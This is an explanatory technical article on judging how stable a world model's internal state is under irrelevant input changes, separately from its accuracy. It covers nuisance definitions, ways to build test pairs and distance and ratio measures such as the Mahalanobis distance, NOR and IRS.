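# Judging the stability of a world model's internal state separately from its accuracy

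## What are a world model's internal state, its accuracy and its stability?

A world model is a machine-learning model that turns observations of an environment into a compact internal description and predicts how that description will change, usually in response to an action. Engineers use world models so that a robot or a game-playing program can try out actions in a learned simulation before taking them. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when people built most predictive models by hand, as equations or simulators. Neural networks now learn such models from recorded data, often directly from video frames.

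Researchers have mostly judged world models by their accuracy, meaning some form of agreement with the truth. Stability is a separate property, meaning how little a model's internal state changes when something irrelevant changes in the input, such as lighting, background or sensor noise. A model can have one without the other, so stability may need its own test. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from simulated control tasks and small models.

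### The parts of a world model

In Push-T, a common test task, an agent in a simulated two-dimensional scene has to push a block into a target position. The model receives only pictures of the scene.

The first part of a world model, the encoder, takes an observation o and outputs a list of numbers, z = enc(o). This list is the internal state, also called the latent state, the embedding or the representation. In LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small model from 2026, the encoder turns each picture into a single vector of 192 numbers. The true state is the set of facts about the scene that the vector should capture, here the positions of the agent and the block and the block's angle. Training does not assign any of the 192 numbers to any of these facts.

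The predictor takes the current internal state z and an action a, and outputs a forecast of the next state, ẑ′ = pred(z, a). Feeding each forecast back in with the next action in a given sequence produces a chain of predicted states, called a rollout.

The planner uses rollouts to choose what to do. It encodes a picture of the goal as z_g, rolls the model forward for H steps under each candidate action sequence, and scores the last predicted state by its squared distance from the goal:

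cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

A common search procedure draws many random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest scores, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats. The agent then carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. The score uses the distance between two internal states as a proxy for the distance between two arrangements of the scene. Because it doesn't measure the block directly, a shadow that changes either state can also change the score.

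World models differ in what their training forces the encoder to keep. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, which learns by reconstruction. A decoder has to rebuild the input image from an internal state that combines the encoder's output with a running memory of earlier steps. DreamerV3 uses an actor instead of a planner. The actor is a network that picks each action from the current internal state without looking ahead.

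Other designs predict internal states and leave the pixels alone. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, take DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a very large collection of pictures, freeze it, and train a predictor of its future outputs, with one vector for each patch of the image. A decoder is optional and serves only to let people look at the forecasts. LeWM, from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the general name for models that learn by predicting future internal states instead of images. Its training loss has two terms:

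loss = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here z′ is the encoding of the frame that actually came next. SIGReg is a penalty that pushes the collection of internal states, Z, towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal width in every direction. Its weight, λ, is 0.1 by default. Without the penalty, the encoder could make the first term zero by outputting the same vector for every frame, a failure called collapse.

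### Prediction error, probe accuracy and task success

The word "accuracy" covers several measurements in this literature, and they do not always agree.

Prediction error compares a forecast with what came next. In DreamerV3 the comparison can be between images. In DINO-WM and LeWM it is between the predicted internal state and the encoding of the next frame, so the encoder supplies both the starting point and the target. A low error then shows that the internal state is predictable, but a predictable state may still lack the block's angle. A model can also forecast outside data well without tracking the underlying state. *State of Mind* (2026), a work on models of brain activity, reports that this can happen where an outside stimulus strongly drives the recorded signal, because the model can predict the response that the stimulus always produces without tracking the brain's own state.

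A probe checks the internal state directly against the truth. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects internal states together with the true values from the simulator, and trains a small model to predict the values from the states. According to *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), a linear probe measures how directly accessible a quantity is, while a probe with a small neural network (an MLP) shows whether the state retains the quantity in any recoverable form. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues read the block's angle from LeWM's state with a correlation of 0.902 using a linear probe and 0.990 using an MLP. For PLDM, an earlier JEPA with a seven-term training loss, the figures were 0.745 and 0.972. PLDM looks much worse than LeWM under the linear probe, but the MLP result shows that its state retains most of the information about the angle in a less directly accessible form.

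Probes also show which facts are hard to capture. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that velocities were harder to decode than other quantities, and that models working from pixels did much worse than models given the physical variables as input. A model working from pixels has to infer those variables from images and how they change over time.

Task success, meaning the share of goals reached or the score in a game, is a result of the whole system rather than a property of the internal state, because it also depends on the planner or actor, the task and the data. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, show how far task success can differ from the quality of the world model. They reproduced five agents that learn using a world model, froze each world model after training, and trained a new policy (a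 rule for choosing actions) from scratch entirely inside it. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. In the real game, STORM scored 18.7 with its original policy and −21.0 with the new one, while DreamerV3 fell from −5.5 to −20.9. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in 23 for DreamerV3 and in all 26 for STORM. Each agent had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is too consistent to be chance. Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model which keeps learning alongside its agent only has to be accurate near the agent's current behaviour. Their follow-up test supported this for some of the five agents but not for others.

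Lower prediction error does not always bring more task success, either. On a navigation task called Wall, Zhou and colleagues compared image encoders inside the same world-model design. With a ResNet encoder, the model had an image-prediction error of 0.002 and reached 12 percent of its goals. With DINOv2's single summary vector, it had twice the error, 0.004, but reached 58 percent. A small agent in the wrong place may barely change an error averaged over the whole image, which would explain the result, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to the spatial detail lost when an encoder compresses an image into one vector. The *stable-worldmodel* experiments found a similar mismatch using errors between internal states. Maes and colleagues ran 256 Push-T trajectories in each of four settings, from the training data to random behaviour with altered colours, shapes and sizes, and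 the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

### Stability across test pairs

Measuring stability requires a different kind of experiment, which uses test pairs. A test pair is two inputs, x and x′, with the same true state but different values of a nuisance, a factor that changes the input but should not matter for the purpose at hand. The smaller the difference between enc(x) and enc(x′) over many pairs, the more stable the internal state. Invariance is the ideal case, in which there is no difference for any pair. One can compare the model's predictions from the two states in the same way.

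A simulator can easily produce such pairs. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) fixes one simulator state, renders it again with different background textures or lighting, and measures the distance between the model's two internal states, relative to the typical distance between its states for different scenes. The experimenter has to know that the true state is the same in both pictures, but not what that state is.

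A stability measurement does not show whether a model's predictions are correct. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rolls a clean view and a disturbed view of the same scene forward under the same actions and measures how far the forecasts diverge. The paper states that this measures consistency, not prediction accuracy, because both forecasts can be wrong together, and that a model that always produced the same state would pass. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) reports three separate measurements: the shift between paired observations of one physical trajectory, the prediction error, and how well a probe can recover the nuisance from the internal state.

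### Four encoders

A toy example shows that accuracy and stability can occur in every combination. Let the true state s be 0 if a block is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Let the nuisance n be 0 if a lamp is off and 1 if it is on. The two are independent and each value has probability one half, so the four inputs are equally likely. Here are four encoders, each with the score of the best possible probe for s and the distance the internal state moves when the lamp switches but the block stays put.

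| Internal state | Probe accuracy for s | Movement when n changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 100% | 0 | accurate and stable |
| (s, 3n) | 100% | 3 | accurate, not stable |
| a constant | 50% | 0 | stable, not accurate |
| n | 50% | 1 | neither |

The probe can copy the answer from s alone. From the pair (s, 3n), it copies the first number and gives the second a weight of zero. From a constant, it scores no better than chance. The same is true for n, because half of the inputs with the lamp on have the block on the left and half have it on the right.

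Prediction error would not distinguish these encoders. If neither the block nor the lamp changes between steps, a predictor that copies its input makes no error with any of the encoders.

The pair (s, 3n) gets a perfect score on a probe, but it can mislead a planner that compares states by distance. Suppose the goal picture shows the block on the right with the lamp off, so that z_g = (1, 0). With the block on the right and the lamp on, the internal state is (1, 3), at a squared distance of 9 from the goal. With the block on the left and the lamp off, it is (0, 0), at a squared distance of only 1, so the planner measures the wrong arrangement as nearer to the goal than the right one. This happens because a plain distance counts every number in the vector, whereas a probe can learn to ignore the second. The harm depends on which plans are compared. If every candidate plan ends with the lamp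 on, each squared distance includes the same extra 9, and the order of the plans does not change.

The example also assumes that s and n are independent. If the lamp were on in 90 percent of the frames with the block on the right, and off in 90 percent of those with the block on the left, a probe would read s from the state n with 90 percent accuracy. An experimenter who looked only at that score would think the encoder was fairly good, but the probe's accuracy would drop to 50 percent once the lamp and the block varied independently.

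### Other meanings of "stability"

Much of the literature uses "stable" to describe training. LeWM's full title includes the word, by which Maes and colleagues mean that the training losses fall smoothly, whereas PLDM's seven loss terms fluctuate, and that their method avoids collapse with only one setting to tune. Hafner and colleagues likewise write of stable learning because one fixed configuration of DreamerV3 works on more than 150 tasks. A smooth loss curve doesn't show how an encoder will do on test pairs. In the toy case, even the encoder that outputs only the lamp's setting could have trained smoothly.

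"Geometric stability" is even further from this meaning of stability, because measuring it involves no change to the input. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduces a score called Shesha, which measures how well the layout of a set of internal states is preserved when only some of the coordinates are available. The procedure splits the coordinates at random into two halves, uses each half to compute the distances between all pairs of samples, and compares how the two halves rank those distances. The score is the average rank correlation over 30 such splits, and a value near 1 means that the two halves give nearly the same layout. An encoder that stored only the background pattern, repeated redundantly across all its coordinates, could score near 1 even though its internal state changed whenever the background did.

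Rotating a set of internal states preserves all the distances between them, including the distance across any test pair, yet in Raju's demonstration a rotation reduced the Shesha score from 0.903 to near zero. Raju also tested whether 170 pretrained vision models with higher scores on clean images lost less usefulness on corrupted ones. That link would have produced a negative correlation, but the correlation was −0.03 on one image collection, with a confidence interval that included zero, and +0.26 on the other, which is weak and in the opposite direction.

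## Which input changes should the state ignore, and how are test pairs made?

Whether a change is irrelevant depends on what the model is for. In Push-T, the block's colour is normally a nuisance. But if there are two blocks and the goal is to move the red one, colour is part of the true state, and an encoder that ignores it will fail. According to *Visual Representations* (2014), a theoretical paper on image encodings, the task determines which factors are nuisances, and without a task the only optimal encoding is the trivial one that stores all the data. Models such as LeWM train without rewards and receive their goals later, so whoever tests one still has to specify the goals the model should be able to reach.

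### Three definitions of a nuisance

One definition comes from statistics. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call n a nuisance for a task y if n affects the input but is independent of y. They write this as I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a world model, the task is to predict the future, and the useful question is whether n adds anything for someone who already knows the true state s and the actions a:

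I(future states; n | s, a) = 0

The condition on s matters for the lamp that is usually on when the block is on the right. The original definition doesn't count the lamp as a nuisance for the task of locating the block, because the lamp and the block's position are not independent. The conditional version does count it as a nuisance, because the lamp adds no information about the block's position once that position is known.

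This definition has two weaknesses. The tester needs a list of the facts in the true state before applying it, and the result depends on what the agent did in the recordings. If the agent never went near an obstacle, the obstacle's position adds nothing to the forecasts, although it would matter if the agent went there.

Bisimulation is a rule that helps to draw up the list. Two situations count as the same state when every action has the same consequences in both, so a factor is a nuisance if changing it changes no action's consequences. An and colleagues base their consistency test on this rule. For training, researchers often use a graded version, a distance that grows as the consequences diverge. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, who add a bisimulation encoder to DINO-WM, start from this one:

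d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ · W₁(P(· | z), P(· | z′))

Here r is the average immediate reward and P is the distribution of next states, both under the agent's current policy. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much one distribution has to shift to become the other. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later differences less weight.

Because this distance averages over one policy's actions, it can merge situations that an agent needs to tell apart. Suppose a light shows which of two buttons gives a reward of 1, and the light has no effect on what happens next. An agent that presses buttons at random gets an average reward of one half whatever the light shows, so both terms are zero, and so is the distance between the two situations, even though the best action differs. The strict rule compares every action separately, so it distinguishes them.

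Toso and colleagues drop the reward term because JEPAs train on recordings without rewards, and a reward would tie the internal state to one task. Without that term, the equation has a trivial solution. In the standard form of the metric, W₁ uses the same distance d to compare the next states, so setting every distance to zero satisfies the equation. Toso and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the internal states spread out, but only in directions that the background does not dominate. What counts as relevant therefore depends partly on where the designers apply the penalty, not only on the metric.

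The last definition uses control, and a nuisance is whatever the agent cannot influence. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) calls this part of the scene exogenous noise. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, divide the true state into a controllable part c and an uncontrollable part u, and assume that each develops separately:

T(c′, u′ | c, u, a) = T_c(c′ | c, a) · T_u(u′ | u)

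T gives the probability of the next state, and the camera image shows the controllable and uncontrollable parts together. The equation makes the strong assumption that the uncontrollable part, u, never affects the controllable part, since u does not appear in T_c. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that the split works for background pixels or noise but not for things that directly interfere with the task, such as an object that blocks the view of it.

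### A moving obstacle

A small environment from *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018) shows where the definitions differ. The agent moves a square around a 24-by-24-pixel image while a short bar moves on its own. The square returns to its starting point if it hits the bar. In one version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a particular spot.

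The bar is a nuisance under the definition by control, because the agent cannot control it. It is not a nuisance under bisimulation, because moving left has different consequences when the bar is there. It is also not a nuisance under the statistical definition if the true state contains only the square's position and the recordings include collisions, since the bar's position then helps predict the square's future position. The equation of Byrd and colleagues no longer holds with the bar present, because c′ now depends on u.

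The table lists other factors. "Keep" means the internal state should register the factor, and "ignore" means the factor is a nuisance.

| Factor | Judged by effect on the square's movement | Judged by effect on movement or reward | Judged by the agent's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Dots that pass through the square | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Bar that sends the square back | keep | keep | ignore |
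| Marker showing which spot pays | ignore | keep | ignore |
| Lamp the agent can switch, with no other effect | ignore | ignore | keep |

The agent does not control a goal marker shown in the image, so an internal state built around control will not encode it. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) lists this as a limitation of its own method. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) avoids the problem by defining the irrelevant part of the input as whatever carries no information about the reward.

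Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained small encoders on a similar case. One corner of a 12-by-12-pixel picture showed one of two values, and the agent earned a reward if its action matched that value. The value changed at random from step to step, so the agent could neither control nor predict it. Four JEPA variants trained without rewards lost the value. A linear probe read it with only 51 or 52 percent accuracy, when guessing gives 50. A variant trained with reward labels reached 100 percent, and 77 percent when only one step in fifty had a label. These tiny synthetic scenes show that the loss can happen, but not how common it is elsewhere. On pairs that differ only in that corner, the encoders trained without rewards would look stable, and a tester who defined nuisances as anything the agent cannot control would count this as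 a success, even though the encoders had lost information the agent needed to earn its reward.

Factors that an agent cannot control but that still matter are common outside the laboratory. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) cites share prices for a small investor and weather for a reservoir operator. *World Models* (2026), a survey, cites other vehicles' behaviour. It describes a method that separates such dynamics and treats them as noise that a plan must be robust to, but a driver still has to know where another car is to plan around it.

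Bisimulation with rewards is therefore the safest of these rules for a model with one fixed task. If the model will receive many goals, a factor should count as a nuisance only if it affects none of them. Control is useful as a separate label. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, dividing the internal state into four groups according to whether the agent can control a factor and whether the factor is relevant to the reward.

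### Four ways to make a test pair

The simplest way to make a test pair is to alter a recorded frame. The scene cannot change, because the tester computes the second picture from the first. This works on both real and simulated recordings. An and colleagues add random noise, blur the picture or resize it by a factor of 0.25. *Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) uses five visual faults: darkening, overexposure, motion blur, a 45-by-45-pixel patch that temporarily hides part of the view, and simulated water drops over 20 percent of the picture.

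The true state stays the same in all of these, but the picture may no longer show it. Overexposure sets every pixel beyond the maximum to the same value, which erases any detail there. A patch can cover the block, and a strong blur can hide its angle. No encoder can recover a fact that its input no longer contains. An alteration that removes such a fact no longer counts as a nuisance, because a good internal state may have to change to reflect the greater uncertainty.

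One way to check whether altered pictures still contain the true state is to train a separate model to read the state directly from them. If it does as well as a similar model trained on clean pictures, the information is still there. If it does worse, either the alteration has removed information or the separate model is too weak to find it. The answer can also depend on how many frames the world model receives. If a patch hides a stationary block, an encoder that sees only that frame can't recover the block's position, but a model with a history may get it from an earlier frame.

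Re-rendering a simulator state with new lighting, textures or background allows large changes in appearance without hiding anything, but it risks accidentally changing the scene itself. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) separately changed six factors in simulated houses where an agent had to find an object such as a bed: surface materials, lighting, the sky, clutter, the look of the goal object and the look of other objects. For each altered house, the paper checked in the simulator that the agent could reach the same floor positions, that every starting position was still reachable and that the number of goal objects was the same. Even so, swapping the goal object for another of its type changed the shortest distance to its surface by up to 0.49 metres.

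Not every simulator setting is suitable for making test pairs, because some change what happens in the scene. The platform stable-worldmodel, from Maes and colleagues, can vary geometry and physics as well as appearance. A larger agent touches the block sooner, and lower friction lets the block slide further. Of the six altered tasks in *CausalDreamer*, two change only the background, one replaces a cube with a banana, and three have a new maze layout. An average score over all six therefore measures both how well the model copes with new situations and how well it ignores irrelevant changes.

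A moving background requires a third design, because the nuisance has its own trajectory. The tester renders every combination of several agent trajectories and several background trajectories. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses four of each. Two videos with the same agent trajectory and different backgrounds form a test pair. This design also removes accidental links, such as the one between the lamp and the block, because every agent trajectory appears with every background.

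The design works only if the two sets of trajectories do not interact. If the background contains the bar from the earlier example, the same actions can leave the square in different places, and the two videos no longer show the same true state. Toso and colleagues avoid this by using coloured dots that move through a maze without colliding with the agent.

The fourth method changes the frame history while the simulator state stays fixed. Suppose the model receives three frames, [A, B, C], with C the latest. Lee and Zhang replace an older frame to get [A, A, C], or the latest one to get [A, B, B]. They also drop each new frame with 40 percent probability and repeat the last one received, or deliver the whole history 5 or 10 steps late.

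These faults remove different information. The history [A, A, C] still shows where everything is now but distorts the evidence about speed. The history [A, B, B] omits the present position of a moving block and makes the block appear to have stopped. A delay is harmless if nothing has moved in the meantime. Otherwise, the missing frames contain information the model needs, and its internal state can be out of date without being unstable. It also matters which frames reached the planner. In Lee and Zhang's 50 tasks, random loss affected the planner's history in 46 but removed the latest frame in only 21. Two different routes to the same situation also form a test pair, which is especially useful for sequence models.

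### Average case, worst case and strength

The tester also has to choose how to combine the results from the test pairs. An average over typical changes estimates how far the internal state will move in ordinary use, but it can hide rare failures. If 99 out of 100 lighting settings move the state by 0.1 and one moves it by 5, the average is only 0.149. To partly address this, An and colleagues apply five random noise patterns to each of 100 recorded histories, average the five results for each history, and report the 90th percentile across the histories. This gives more weight to sensitive histories than an average would, but it can still miss rare failures. In the lighting example, the 90th percentile is still 0.1.

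A worst-case test searches for the most damaging change within a stated limit. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) allow alterations that change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε and leave the true state intact. To define when the true state is intact, they assign every possible picture to the nearest clean picture. If every two clean pictures are at least ε₀ apart, a picture altered by less than ε₀/2 remains closest to its original.

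Rathbun and colleagues call a model robust if no alteration within these boundaries changes its prediction of the next state. They define accuracy on clean pictures separately, and prove that a model predicts correctly on all altered pictures if and only if it is both robust and accurate on clean ones. The accuracy requirement rules out a model that is robust only because it always makes the same prediction.

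The worst-case test matters most where someone might tamper with the input. It does not replace re-rendering, because new wallpaper changes many pixels by a large amount, far beyond a small ε. A failed search also does not prove that a model is robust, since a better search might find a damaging alteration.

The strength of a change also needs care, because how much it alters the picture is a poor guide to its effect on the agent. Srivastava and colleagues measured how far each change shifted the distribution of colours, on a scale from 0 to 255. A new goal object shifted it by about 1 but reduced the success rate of PPO, an agent without a world model, from 94 to 58 percent. New lighting shifted it by about 5 and left PPO's success rate at 95 percent. The altered distance to the goal probably doesn't explain the drop, because in the house where that distance changed most, TD-MPC2, an agent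 with a world model, still succeeded 99 percent of the time, while PPO fell to 33 percent.

Testing at a single strength chosen by eye can therefore mislead. Testing at a series of strengths, from zero up to the point where the picture starts to lose relevant information, shows how quickly the internal state begins to move. An and colleagues use pairs with no added noise to check the procedure, because two identical inputs should give identical results.

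### What to match across the pair

If a test goes beyond the encoder to forecasts or plans, everything except the nuisance has to match, including the goal picture, which is easy to overlook. The encoder that outputs (s, 3n) placed a correctly positioned block far from the goal only because the lamp was off in the goal picture. If the lamp is on in both pictures, the distance is 0 and the score doesn't reflect the encoder's sensitivity to the lamp. An and colleagues and Lee and Zhang both alter only the observations, not the goal picture. A test that alters both is legitimate if the lamp would be on in both in real use, but it measures something different.

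The actions must also match across a test pair, because forecasts made under different action sequences should differ even with a perfectly stable encoder. An and colleagues therefore use the recorded actions for both inputs. Matching the actions is harder with a planner, which chooses its own through a random search. Two searches from the same clean picture can return different plans because they drew different candidates. Lee and Zhang solve this by scoring the same 300 candidate plans from both inputs, which isolates the effect of the input change on the ranking.

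An and colleagues also compare pairs of complete searches that start from the same initial distribution and use the same random draws. If both searches select the same group of best candidates in every round, they return the same action. Once the groups differ, the later candidates differ too, even though the random draws still match. A fixed set of candidates is better for measuring how the nuisance affects the ranking, while paired searches show what the planner would do.

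### A short protocol

For a first test of a world model on a task such as Push-T, a tester can proceed as follows.

1. Write down the goals the model should serve and the facts that make up the true state, including velocities if they matter.
2. List the candidate nuisances. Remove any that could change the result or reward of some action, even if the agent cannot control them.
3. Change one factor at a time, at several strengths including zero. Use combined changes as a separate test.
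4. Check in the simulator that positions, contacts and reachable space are the same. Then check that the altered input still shows the facts on the list, and set aside the pairs that fail.
5. Encode both inputs. For forecasts, use the same actions. For plans, also use the same goal picture and either the same candidates or the same random draws.
6. Run the planner several times on the clean input with different random draws, to see how much its plans vary when no nuisance is present.
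7. Report the average, a high percentile and the largest change found, with the strength and number of pairs. Include some pairs with different true states, to detect collapse.

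## How is a change in the internal state measured?

The simplest measurement on a test pair is the distance between its two internal states:

D = ‖enc(x) − enc(x′)‖

D is meaningful only relative to a scale. Multiplying every internal state by 10 and adjusting the predictor to match makes D ten times larger, but the planner still ranks its plans in the same order because every squared distance in its score grows by the same factor of 100.

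Real encoders differ in scale by much more than that. Shi and colleagues compared LeWM with another JEPA in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where a ball moves independently of the agent. Using a squared measure, they found that the ball's motion accounted for a variation of 62.2 in LeWM's states and 0.025 in the other model's. The agent's own motion, which the states should reflect, accounted for 164.8 and 0.060. Dividing the ball's figure by the agent's gives 0.38 for LeWM and 0.42 for the other model, so LeWM is slightly more stable relative to its response to the agent's motion. Without that division, LeWM would appear almost 2,500 times less stable.

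### Choosing a scale

One common scale is the distance between random inputs. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, use it for image classifiers:

sensitivity = E‖enc(x) − enc(x′)‖ / E‖enc(u) − enc(v)‖

E is an average, estimated from 10,000 pairs. The images x and x′ show the same object on the same background and differ only in an alteration such as a rotation or a change of hue. The images u and v are any two from the same collection. A result of 0 means invariance, and a result near 1 means that the alteration moves the state about as far as replacing the whole image with another.

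The measured sensitivity depends on which scenes are in the collection. Adding very different scenes increases the distance between random inputs, which lowers the sensitivity even though the encoder is the same. A score from a hundred different rooms therefore can't be compared with a score from one tabletop.

Another scale is the usual spread of the features. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, use the Mahalanobis distance:

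D_M = √((z − z′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z′))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to changes in directions where states usually vary a lot and more weight to changes in directions where they vary little.

The toy encoder that outputs (s, 3n), with s for the block's position and n for the lamp, shows the effect of measuring changes in standard deviations. Over the four equally likely inputs, the first number has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second 1.5. Moving the block changes the first number by 1 and switching the lamp changes the second by 3, so each change is 2 standard deviations. The encoder (s, 0.003n) would give the same two results, even though switching the lamp barely changes its state.

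The Mahalanobis distance is therefore a reasonable choice if the internal state feeds into something that can rescale the features, such as a linear probe or an actor network. It's a poor choice for a planner that adds up plain squared differences, because (s, 3n) would badly mislead that planner while (s, 0.003n) would barely affect it. In LeWM the two distances should roughly agree, apart from a constant factor, to the extent that SIGReg gives the states equal width in every direction.

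The answer also depends on which inputs are used to compute the covariance. If the lamp was off in all of them, the second number never varied and Σ has no inverse. Testers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible, but then the constant determines how large the lamp's effect appears.

Cosine distance measures the angle between two states and ignores their lengths:

D_cos = 1 − (z · z′) / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

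A change in the state also has to be compared with the typical difference between scenes. Suppose an encoder outputs (10, s, n), where s is the block's position (0 for left, 1 for right) and n is the lamp (0 for off, 1 for on). With the block on the left, switching on the lamp changes the state from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between these states is 0.995, but this doesn't show that the state is stable. Moving the block with the lamp off also gives 0.995, because the constant 10 dominates every state. Dividing the cosine distance across the test pair by the average cosine distance between different scenes corrects for this. If the different scenes are the two block positions, the result is 1, so the lamp changes the state as much as the block does.

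Ericsson and Gouk deal with the shared component differently, by subtracting the average state and standardising the features before they compute the angle. Even then, angle and distance can disagree, because distance grows with the lengths of the two vectors as well as with the angle between them. They tested several image encoders on 1,000 photographs, comparing each photograph with crops of it enlarged to a standard size. An encoder trained on labelled images had an average Mahalanobis distance of 57.4, and one trained to match cropped and flipped copies of the same image had 59.4, so the first appeared more stable. By cosine similarity, the second appeared more stable, with 0.25 against 0.18. For most of the other alterations, the two measures agreed about which kind of training gave the most stable encoder.

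A scale designed for world models is the distance that the state normally moves in one time step:

step ratio = ‖enc(x) − enc(x′)‖ / E‖enc(o_{t+1}) − enc(o_t)‖

Here o_t and o_{t+1} are consecutive frames from ordinary recordings. A step ratio of 5 means that the lamp moves the state as far as five typical steps of motion in one direction would. The ratio is easy to relate to planning, because a planner compares states a few steps apart. However, doubling the frame rate roughly halves the movement per step and so doubles the ratio, and recordings in which the agent mostly stands still also inflate it. If the background flickers from frame to frame, this nuisance adds to the denominator and makes the encoder look more stable than it is.

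The right scale depends on the purpose. For a planner like LeWM's, it makes sense to measure the change as plain distance, divided by the distance between states that the planner has to tell apart.

### Single units and whole layers

All these measures treat the internal state as one vector. Older work measures single units, the individual numbers that a network computes. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, trace this work to Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed the first such measure in 2009. A unit "fires" when its value exceeds a threshold, which the experimenter sets so that the unit fires on 1 percent of all inputs. The score is the unit's firing rate on altered versions of chosen inputs divided by its overall rate. A unit that fires on every altered version scores 1/0.01 = 100, and a unit that fires on them only as often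 as on inputs overall scores 1.

Quiroga and colleagues object that the threshold is arbitrary and that the idea of firing, borrowed from biology, has limited value for modern networks. They use variances instead. For one unit, they build a grid of values with a row for each input and a column for each alteration. The variance along a row shows how much the alterations change the unit's value for one input, and the variance down a column shows how much the value differs between inputs under the same alteration. Their normalised variance is the ratio of the two averages:

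NV = average row variance / average column variance

A value of 0 means the alterations have no effect on the unit, and a value above 1 means they affect it more than a change of input does. If a unit never varies, the ratio is 0/0, and Quiroga and colleagues set it to 1 as a compromise. If a unit varies only with the alterations, they set the ratio to infinity.

They also describe a yes-or-no version, which uses analysis of variance, a standard statistical test, to check whether a unit's average value differs between alterations. This test can miss changes that cancel out. If the lamp raises a unit's value when the block is on the left and lowers it by the same amount when the block is on the right, the average over both positions stays the same and the unit passes. NV would detect the change because it computes the variance for each input separately.

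Another weakness of single-unit scores in world models is that they depend on the choice of axes. In the state (s, 3n), the first number has an NV of 0 and the second an infinite one, so the nuisance appears to be confined to one unit that could be removed. Rotating the state by 45 degrees gives (s + 3n)/√2 and (s − 3n)/√2, each with an NV of 9. The rotation preserves every distance, so a planner would behave identically. SIGReg treats all directions alike and so does not favor any set of axes in the encoder's output, which means a count of stable units is not very informative for a model like LeWM.

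Adding up the variances over all units before dividing solves this problem. For the toy encoder, the total ratio is 9 both before and after the rotation. Quiroga and colleagues do something similar for image layers, where a feature map holds one value for each position in the picture. They average the variances over all positions before dividing, because the ratios at single positions can vary wildly. However, in a model such as DINO-WM, which keeps one vector per image patch, averaging can hide a disturbance that strongly affects a few patches.

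Quiroga and colleagues found that a network's pattern of invariance hardly changed when they retrained the network from different random starting weights, but did change with the dataset and the type of alteration. A stability score therefore describes an encoder together with a particular set of inputs and alterations, and a report of the score should name all three.

### The nuisance compared with the true state

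Shi and colleagues apply the same idea to whole vectors. Using their combinations of agent and background trajectories, they compute a ratio called NOR. With z(s, n) for the internal state that belongs to true state s and nuisance value n, it is:

NOR = E‖z(s, n) − z(s, n′)‖ / E‖z(s, n) − z(s′, n)‖

The NOR divides the change in the internal state when only the nuisance varies by the change when only the true state varies. In the ratio of Speicher and colleagues, the random pairs in the denominator vary in everything, including the nuisance. An encoder that responds only to the nuisance therefore has a sensitivity of 1 by their formula but an infinite NOR.

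The value of NOR depends on which factor the tester calls the nuisance. If a model has a single undivided state, swapping the two roles inverts the ratio. In the driving simulator CARLA, LeWM had a NOR of 0.136 with the other traffic as the nuisance and 7.38, its reciprocal, with the agent's own motion as the nuisance. The same state is therefore very stable for locating the agent but very unstable for locating the traffic. To get low values for both, Shi and colleagues train two separate parts on top of the frozen encoder, one for the agent and one for everything else that moves.

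A ratio can also improve without the nuisance having less effect. In one of the MiniGrid comparisons, extra training on the agent's true position lowered the ratio of ball-driven to agent-driven variation from 0.384 to 0.382. The ball-driven variation rose from 0.0135 to 0.0140, but the agent-driven variation rose by a larger proportion. Reporting the numerator and denominator alongside the ratio makes such cases visible.

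Because NOR is built from averages, it can hide a few large failures. The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), which Suter and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for the most damaging nuisance value instead. In the same notation it is:

IRS = 1 − E_s[max_n ‖z(s, n) − z̄(s)‖] / max_{s,n} ‖z(s, n) − z̄‖

z̄(s) is the average internal state for true state s over all nuisance values, and z̄ is the average over everything. For each true state, the tester finds the nuisance value that moves the internal state furthest from z̄(s), then averages these largest deviations. The denominator is the largest deviation of any kind. A score of 1 means no nuisance value in the test moves the internal state. Shi and colleagues use a grouped form, Group-IRS, which they compute separately for each scene and moment before averaging.

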